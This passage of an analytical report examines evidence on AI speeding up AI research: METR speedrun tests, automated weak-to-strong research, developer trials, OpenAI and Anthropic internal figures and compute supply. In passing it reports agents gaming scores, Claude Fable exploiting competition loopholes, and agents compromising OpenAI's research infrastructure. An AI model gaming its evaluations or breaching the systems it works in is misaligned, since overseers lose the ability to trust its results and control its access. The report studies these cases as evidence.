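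METR then gave six AI models 32 chips each, up to five days to work, and a budget of $10,000 for both the model and its experiments. They started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. METR re-ran their solutions many times and found that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation in the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. At METR's estimated rate, people would make it about 4% faster for $10,000.

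The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents' gains were small whether or not this assumption holds. People, by comparison, had cut the training time by 57% since early 2025. However, the starting record already included some improvements made by AI. If the apple-picking model is right, these left fewer improvements for the agents to find.

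Some of the gains were also of little use outside the competition. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, which accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The best one was an overhaul of the code that loads training data, which GPT-5.5 came up with by studying its own timing logs. But the maintainer described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would help less with other models. The rejected ideas included freezing part of the network just before the network reached the target error, which works only if the target is known in advance.

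People and agents used very different amounts of computation. The two contributors had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, or roughly $300 a record, compared with about $3,600 of labour. One of them said ideas were the bottleneck, not compute. Experiments made up 70–90% of the agents' costs in most runs. METR thinks the agents wasted much of this spending, but the contrast suggests that careful thought can replace many experiments on a problem this small. It is weaker evidence about frontier labs, where a single test can occupy many chips for days.

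Newer models do better on such tasks. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar competition to train an image classifier. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the record of 1.98 seconds, but Claude Fable cut it to 1.828 seconds, a gain of 7.6%. Fable also exploited loopholes in the rules, so people had to separate the real gain from the apparent one.

METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September 2026, included a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Mythos 5.1 was much better at it than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, although METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models specifically for similar tasks. On two tasks that required more judgement and open-ended reasoning, Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level. METR suspected that a significant part of AI research provides much less feedback than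 a speedrun does.

### Whether small-scale results carry over to large models

An AI agent can try hundreds of ideas on a small model, but a frontier lab needs ideas that work on a large one. A project on weak-to-strong supervision illustrates the difference. In this kind of training, a weak model labels the examples from which a stronger model learns, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

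score = (result with weak labels − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model would answer 80% correctly after training on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% after training on the weak model's labels instead, it has recovered 75% of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the two models on a set of chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computation and model use.

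The agents had several advantages. They could start from the researchers' code and submit as many solutions as they liked for scoring, and no training run took more than two hours. They also invented new methods, whereas the two people had only tuned existing ones. The result shows that agents can make rapid progress when scoring is automatic and takes few resources, but the gap between 97% and 23% overstates how much better they are at research in general.

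The researchers had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without them quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much as the people had. This is direct evidence that copies of an AI duplicate each other's work and that a simple instruction can reduce the resulting loss of progress.

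Some agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model's labels. The researchers caught and disqualified such solutions, but the $18,000 doesn't include the human attention this took.

The best method transferred fairly well to other tasks with the same small models. It recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, and the coding result was still twice the human baseline. Another of the agents' best methods recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse.

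One of the agents' methods was less successful on a production model. Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data, and it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the range of random variation. Anthropic describes this in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, not 97%.

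The method combined the weak labels with the strong model's own preferences between two answers. On the production data, these preferences were too faint to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking the model for its preferences was too simple, and that the method itself may still work. The result shows that a large gain on a small model can disappear on a big one, though one attempt with one idea can't show how often small-scale discoveries fail.

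A later project, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, again gave the agents measurable goals, in this case better scores on public benchmarks for problems such as deception and sycophancy. Agents can try many ideas this way, but each promising one may still need a test at full scale.

The cost of these larger tests could limit how much agents speed up research. Suppose agents supply thousands of ideas that pass small tests, but a lab can afford only ten large tests a month. If one idea in five survives a large test, the lab gets two improvements a month, and doubling the number of agents doesn't raise that number. If better small tests raise the share that survives to three in five, the lab gets six. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this would be a rise in *x*, which measures how well small experiments predict large ones.

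Small tests can also lead labs to reject good ideas. Hugging Face's rule of discarding whatever hurts a small model seems to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' warning that some innovations look harmful at first. Both may be right, because Hugging Face's test model had 1 billion parameters and its final model only 3 billion. Small tests become less reliable as the gap in size between the test model and the final model grows.

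METR expects that labs can cheaply test many improvements to how they run finished models or tune them after the main training run. For the main run itself, a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on compute to measure a new method's effect accurately. If labs could run fewer large experiments, work on the main run would therefore slow the most, and AI researchers could still make progress elsewhere.

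### Developers with and without AI

Speedruns test agents that work alone, but most AI systems still work with people. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of AI assistance with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers thought that AI had sped them up (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

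The trial is still useful evidence that people can misjudge their own speed, but it is weak evidence about current AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

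METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on three tasks in ten and 5% on the rest. If all the tasks take the same time without AI, the average saving is 21.5%, but if developers held back the first group, the trial would measure only 5%. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept tasks without AI.

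The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These estimates use only the tasks that developers were willing to submit, so they can't correct for the ones left out.

Timing tasks has also become harder, because developers who use agents often work on something else while they wait. Despite these problems, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, though the trial can't establish by how much. Even the 18% saving would make developers about 22% more productive. If AI researchers gained as much, total research effort would rise by only 7%, using Ho and Whitfill's one-third weight on labour. Larger gains are plausible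 with the models released since then, but most of the evidence for them is staff reports of their own speed.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

Part of the 2025 slowdown may have come from code that worked but was not good enough to use. The best models of the time solved 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark where an AI must fix real bugs and automated tests check the results. Software maintainers expect more than passing tests, because they and others will have to build on the code.

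In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Whitfill and three colleagues measured the difference. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so Whitfill and colleagues treated 68% as a perfect score. A model with a 34% approval rate would therefore score 50%.

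After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the bug.

The gap does not show that AI was incapable of writing acceptable code, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected change. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers' scores seemed to rise more slowly than the test scores, but this difference disappears if the comparison includes only the best model at each date.

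The benchmark has since become less informative. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a replacement because of growing contamination, meaning that problems or their solutions have appeared in training data. Even so, a change still needs review and revision after it passes its tests, which can limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI doubles the amount of passing code but half of it needs more work, a team gains less than the benchmark suggests, and its reviewers have more to do.

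### Experiments that could measure the bottlenecks

None of these experiments measures how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. Ho and Whitfill propose measuring this by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve an algorithm. No lab appears to have published such a trial.

METR's speedrun study includes an informal comparison of agents with different amounts of compute. In earlier runs, each agent had 8 chips. When METR raised this to 32 and added tools for running experiments in parallel, the agents spent less time waiting and used up their token budgets about twice as fast. Their experiments also seemed slightly more ambitious. Compute had evidently been limiting them, but the new tools may account for part of the change, and METR didn't report how much more the agents achieved.

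A proper trial could use agents, because a lab can run a hundred times as many agents but can't hire a hundred times as many people. With a hundredfold increase, the CES function predicts 3.9 times the research effort if *σ* ≈ 0.71 and 10 times if *σ* = 1, a large enough difference for an experiment to detect. A poor result might also mean that the agents had duplicated each other's work, so some groups would need more chips as well. Extra chips should help a lot if compute was the limit, but very little if the agents had run out of new ideas.

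Trammell's proposed test with growing groups of agents has not appeared either. The weak-to-strong project compared agents with and without different starting directions, but always used nine agents. METR would also like to compare people working with and without AI on an optimisation problem such as the speedrun, which it expects to be very informative but hard to organise. For software development, it is considering shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer always or never uses AI.

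Ho and Whitfill also ask for tests of how well results from small training runs extrapolate. Gundlach and colleagues did a version of this by comparing transformers with LSTMs at several sizes, but their largest model had only 29 million parameters. A frontier-scale test would take as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it, and they would have to use chips that could otherwise train their next model.

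## Records and staff surveys from inside AI companies

Company records cover a frontier lab's everyday work, including planning, review and large experiments, whereas speedruns and coding trials test isolated tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic both published some of these records in 2026. The companies choose what to release, and most of the figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent use. Activity can grow much faster than progress.

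### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. OpenAI reports that by mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

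eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the number measures running time, so it does not mean that researchers get four times as much done. It amounts to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including the hours of helper agents that other agents start. In an hour, an agent might do what takes a person a day, or it might repeat an approach that has already failed. Ten agents running for an hour each also count the same as one agent running for ten hours, although ten similar agents may partly duplicate each other's work.

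The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August 2026, in data that go back to January 2025. It rose together with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's supply of compute also grew significantly over the same period, and researchers with more chips can run more experiments without any help from agents. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the agents contributed without figures for compute per researcher.

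OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents into Epoch AI's six phases of research. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs later grew notably too. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output. Measuring by output probably understates the agents' role in planning, because a decision about which experiment to run takes few words. But the small share fits OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

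One bottleneck at OpenAI, the need for colleagues' help, seems to have eased. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team replaced its sessions with work on improving other systems. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people that took over this traffic. These declines are better evidence of saved time than hours of agent use, because they show researchers relying less on colleagues.

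AI agents still need supervision on longer tasks. OpenAI says its own measurements show that it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI classifier scored the sessions that had a clear outcome, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But someone had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent that gets stuck while its researcher is busy has to wait, so human attention limits how many agents each researcher can use well, even when the agents are cheap.

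OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures do, because compute and the tasks that are hardest to automate will probably limit it.

### Where the chips went when OpenAI restricted a model

In the summer of 2026, security problems created a natural experiment in how a lab responds when it loses an input. On 20 July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. Compute use for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

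The second restriction was narrower. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, a new class of models, might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks, so OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

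These percentages imply that about 25 of every 100 chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed had been running Astra. Astra lost 15 of those chips and other models gained about 13, so total use fell by only about 2%.

Researchers evidently had other work ready that could use the chips almost at once. We would expect this backlog if compute is scarce, because a lab with more chips than it needs would not have one. The backlog also means that restricting one project sets a lab back less than the fall in that project's activity suggests, because the lab loses only the difference in value between the experiments researchers had planned and the ones they ran instead.

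The figures do not show how large that difference was, because a lab will keep expensive chips busy even if its second-best experiments are much less useful. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with researchers switching models, and the pattern covers one week of one kind of training. Most of the chips that Astra used between 20 July and 6 August were used to test the new security measures, so part of the later fall may reflect the end of those tests. The episode is good evidence that chips can move easily between projects, but it doesn't show whether extra researchers could make up for fewer chips, because the total number of chips in use hardly changed.

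### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026, Anthropic reports, Claude wrote more than 80%. People typed only part of the rest, because other software generated some of it automatically.

The amount of code per person also rose, after staying about constant from 2021 to 2024. In the last quarter of 2025 it was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level, according to an analysis of Anthropic's figures by METR researcher Kwa (2026). It reached 5.8 times that level in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

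People can still be writing plenty of code even when Claude's share is high. If output is eight times its 2024 level and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times the 2024 total. Automatically generated files make up part of that 20%. Most of the increase in output comes from code that Claude added.

Anthropic later tried to measure how much research Claude leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result as one of three indicators for the public. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 task groups. One copy of Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and another rated AI's role from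 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). Level 4 means that AI leads, completing most of the task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26% in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The change may have been more gradual than the jump from 1% to 26% suggests. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement would have raised them all to that level. Claude also did the rating, and it may overstate its own role. Even if the 26% is accurate, it implies little about speed. If it were a share of working time, and Claude cut that time to zero without helping with anything else, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Much of any larger gain would have to come from the tasks that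 people still lead.

Those tasks include choosing what to do next. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Anthropic showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

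Anthropic had picked these moments because the human choice was poor. In 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance whether they are choosing well, so someone who always followed Claude's advice would also override many good decisions. The test shows that Claude's research judgement improved, but not that it was as good as the researchers'.

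### How code review became a bottleneck

When code took longer to write, engineers could review each other's work without much delay. Suppose an engineer spent four hours a week reading colleagues' code. If the colleagues now submit eight times as much and the engineer reads no faster, the reviews take 32 hours, which leaves little time to direct agents or design experiments. Either finished code waits in a queue or reviewers read it less carefully.

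Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as staff produced more code, and describes this as a sign of Amdahl's law. In response, it made an automated Claude reviewer check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. In a test on old code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which skilled engineers had missed. This shows that the reviewer is useful, but it would have missed the rest, which is a reason to keep people involved.

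Better code also takes less time to review. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, although not everyone agreed.

The elasticity in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* implied that unlimited AI code would raise output by only 26% if the amount of human review stayed fixed. At Anthropic, merged code rose eightfold. Each line may be less valuable than before, but review capacity clearly did not stay fixed as the calculation assumes. Anthropic must have reviewed code faster, handed part of the checking to AI, or accepted less scrutiny. Faster review and AI checking ease the bottleneck, while less scrutiny postpones the work of finding bugs.

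Anthropic also says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company has the capacity to pursue. Now that projects are easier to carry out, choosing among them matters more, and this is the part of research where Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and people.

### Staff estimates of their own productivity

Companies also ask staff how much AI helps them. In November 2025, the Anthropic staff who used Claude Opus 4.5 most heavily gave a median estimate of a twofold gain and a mean above threefold. Wunan posted these results on the forum LessWrong and quoted Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that the figures were inflated but thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence against a dramatic acceleration.

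In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which matters because people also use AI for work they would otherwise never have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but nobody would have spent that long on the problem, so the fixes did not save the company four years of work.

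The rise from twofold to fourfold is not a reliable trend, because the first figure came from heavy users and the second from a wider group. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of an earlier survey. It concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the coarse answer options, the framing of the questions and its own experience that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's 2025 trial had shown that such estimates can be badly wrong.

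The March question is difficult even for a careful respondent, because someone who has used agents every day for a year has to imagine doing the same project without them. The tasks that AI shortened most are probably the easiest to remember, while meetings, decisions and waiting for experiments are easy to leave out. The survey is reasonable evidence that staff find AI very useful, but a poor basis for a specific number.

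### From faster researchers to faster progress

In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI's effect on the overall pace of its progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling, and it did not treat the survey result as a fourfold acceleration. It said the gains were mostly in engineering and not in research judgement.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers what the survey answer would mean if it were literally true. It would be as if all of Anthropic's technical employees lost their AI tools but worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

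The dispute is partly about how much labour contributes to progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests the formula

speed of progress = labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>

where labour and compute are multiples of their original levels. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of OpenAI's spending gives labour a smaller weight, about one third. With compute held constant, the two weights lead to different conclusions:

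| Labour speeds up by | Progress speeds up by, at a weight of one third | at a weight of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

If labour's weight is one third, Anthropic's staff could have been four times as productive while overall progress stayed well short of doubling. If it is 0.55, those two claims cannot both be right, because progress doubles once labour is about 3.5 times as fast. So either the staff overestimated their gains or labour matters less than Greenblatt assumes.

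Kwa tries to avoid surveys by starting from the eightfold rise in code. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time on coding, and coding and other work combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, then

researcher speed-up = 8<sup>*β*</sup>

Kwa guesses that *β* is one half, which gives a result of 2.83. A *β* of 0.4 would give 2.3, and 0.6 would give 3.5. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code, so any help with reading, planning or analysis would raise the result.

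One might expect the answer to depend just as strongly on how well code can replace other research work, but it turns out not to. Kwa calculates what an eightfold rise would imply at different values of the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which here applies to coding and other research tasks and not to labour and compute:

| *σ* | Code written per hour of coding, multiplied by | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
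|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When *σ* is low, more code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers spend less of their time coding. To write eight times as much code in less time, they must have become far more productive per hour of coding, which frees a lot of time for other work. When *σ* is high, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller gain per hour is enough to explain the eightfold rise. These two effects nearly cancel out.

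The table also gives some evidence about bottlenecks. Kwa thinks it unlikely that coding had become more than 23 times faster, or that Anthropic's contributors spent less than 17% of their time on it. If Kwa is right, *σ* is at least 0.5. With perfect complements, total code output could not have doubled. Other research tasks can still slow progress, but they limited it less than a strict weakest-link model would predict.

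This argument relies on counting lines of code, but AI often uses more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. With that increase, researchers are only about twice as fast in a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code. Some of the new code may also have little value, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. A commenter on Kwa's post described testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

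Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as fast, though others at METR disagree. Under Greenblatt's formula, overall progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast, which roughly fits Anthropic's statement. This calculation holds compute constant, but Kwa says compute triples every year. By the same formula, this growth alone multiplies research effort by about 1.6 each year.

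### METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident that the speedup was still less than twofold, because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the risk report put the central estimate just below two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

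METR saw these figures because Anthropic had invited it to examine the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of acceleration at a frontier lab so far. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 members of staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

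METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

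The result depends on the choice of models and methods. METR's alternative analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards was about 1.7, and that newer internal models raised it to 1.9. An outsider who looks only at released models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

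All these figures describe tasks that software or a language model can grade. Anthropic's progress could be slower on messy work, and METR is unsure how far benchmark scores reflect wider usefulness. The benchmarks also have few difficult questions left, which makes the most recent progress harder to measure.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is compatible with Anthropic's remarks about code review, because a bottleneck can make progress slower than it would otherwise be without stopping it from accelerating. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

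Readers cannot check the finding about bottlenecks, because Anthropic removed the details. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that was not public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

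In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

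The assessment is stronger evidence than staff surveys or counts of code because it is based on what the models can do. It is also evidence against the lowest forecasts, such as Greenblatt's, which according to Mowshowitz was a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But a twofold pace is far from an intelligence explosion, even by Chan and colleagues' broader definition. Whether the pace will keep rising depends on what caused the doubling.

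### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

That leaves the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that more productive researchers give a company a strong reason to buy them more chips. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, and the price of compute stays the same, Greenblatt's formula implies that the company should also multiply its research compute by *K*. Progress then speeds up by

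*K*<sup>0.55</sup> × *K*<sup>0.45</sup> = *K*

On a logarithmic scale, AI labour directly accounts for 55% of this gain and the extra chips for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% of the acceleration to AI labour and 36% to research compute. In a twofold speed-up, AI labour alone would then contribute a factor of 1.36, compared with 1.74 if it accounted for the whole 80%.

Remarks by Anthropic's staff lend this some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes a researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". But Tadepalli uses a model to infer how much compute the company should have added, and does not observe how much it did add. The inference also depends on the price of chips. If each additional chip costs more than the last, for example because the company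 has to take it from paying customers, the company should add fewer, and AI deserves more of the credit.

Progress was slower before October 2025, although Anthropic was already adding research compute. If that growth was needed just to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, compute can explain an acceleration only to the extent that it grew faster than its earlier trend. Without a record of research compute before and after that date, any estimate of compute's share of the acceleration remains an assumption.

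METR and Tadepalli may also mean different things by "cause". If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, it is reasonable to say that AI indirectly caused the whole gain. But a software-driven explosion would have to happen without those extra chips. With *K* = 2 and no additional compute, the same formula gives a speed-up of 1.46, not 2.

### Figures that labs could publish

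OpenAI thinks the law should require AI companies to track and report their progress towards AI that improves itself. Anthropic's three indicators cover the share of research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have.

Outside checks matter most for the allocation of compute, because a company can easily classify the same use of chips in several ways. Experiments on a new model, for example, may count as capability research or as safety research. Anthropic published a breakdown of its compute use for one week in July 2026. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. A series covering several years would be more useful, because it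 would show whether research compute grew faster after October 2025.

Labs could also report how long finished code waits for review and how often agents need human help. If agents produced more code and waiting times held steady, review would be keeping up, but if waiting times rose, extra agents would mostly be adding to the queue. These figures would show a bottleneck more directly than a count of merged code, which depends on both how fast code is written and how fast it is checked.

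The easiest useful data to collect may be on how researchers divide their time. In Kwa's model, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding and other research tasks are fairly strong complements if researchers now spend about 17% of their time on coding, and good substitutes if they spend about 83%. A company could measure this with a time diary, which would only require staff to record what they did that day, not imagine how they would have worked without AI.

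## Hardware supply: what production, construction and spending figures show

Tadepalli's account of Anthropic's acceleration assumes that a company can buy more chips when its researchers become more productive. That depends on a supply chain in which factories make the chips and their memory, other factories join the two, builders put up data centres, utilities supply power, and lenders finance much of the work in advance. Figures for each stage indicate how fast compute can grow, but not how much a slowdown in that growth harms research.

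### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year since 2020. The total supply of AI compute grows more slowly, as a comparison with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes clear:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
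| OpenAI's total compute, 2023 to 2025 | about 4-fold |
| World stock of AI compute, in 2025 | about 3-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49-fold |

The first figure has a range of 4 to 6 and is uncertain after early 2025, when Epoch AI has little data on closed models. Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023, so their growth has already slowed a lot. Growth may still be slowing, but Epoch AI does not find the latest decline statistically significant and suggests it could be a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Supply can also jump. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

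OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has grown faster than the world's supply, so their share of it has risen. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the two companies together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers used less than half. Much of the rest probably ran recommendation systems, image generators and the models of smaller companies.

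This room for growth will run out. If two companies with 20% of the world's compute quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples, their share will reach about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales suggest it eventually will, their share will reach 80% in three years. After that, their compute can grow little faster than total production. Longer training runs also contribute a factor of 1.4 a year to growth in training compute. That contribution will end once runs reach their practical limit, which would reduce fivefold annual growth to about 3.6-fold.

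### Chips, memory and packaging

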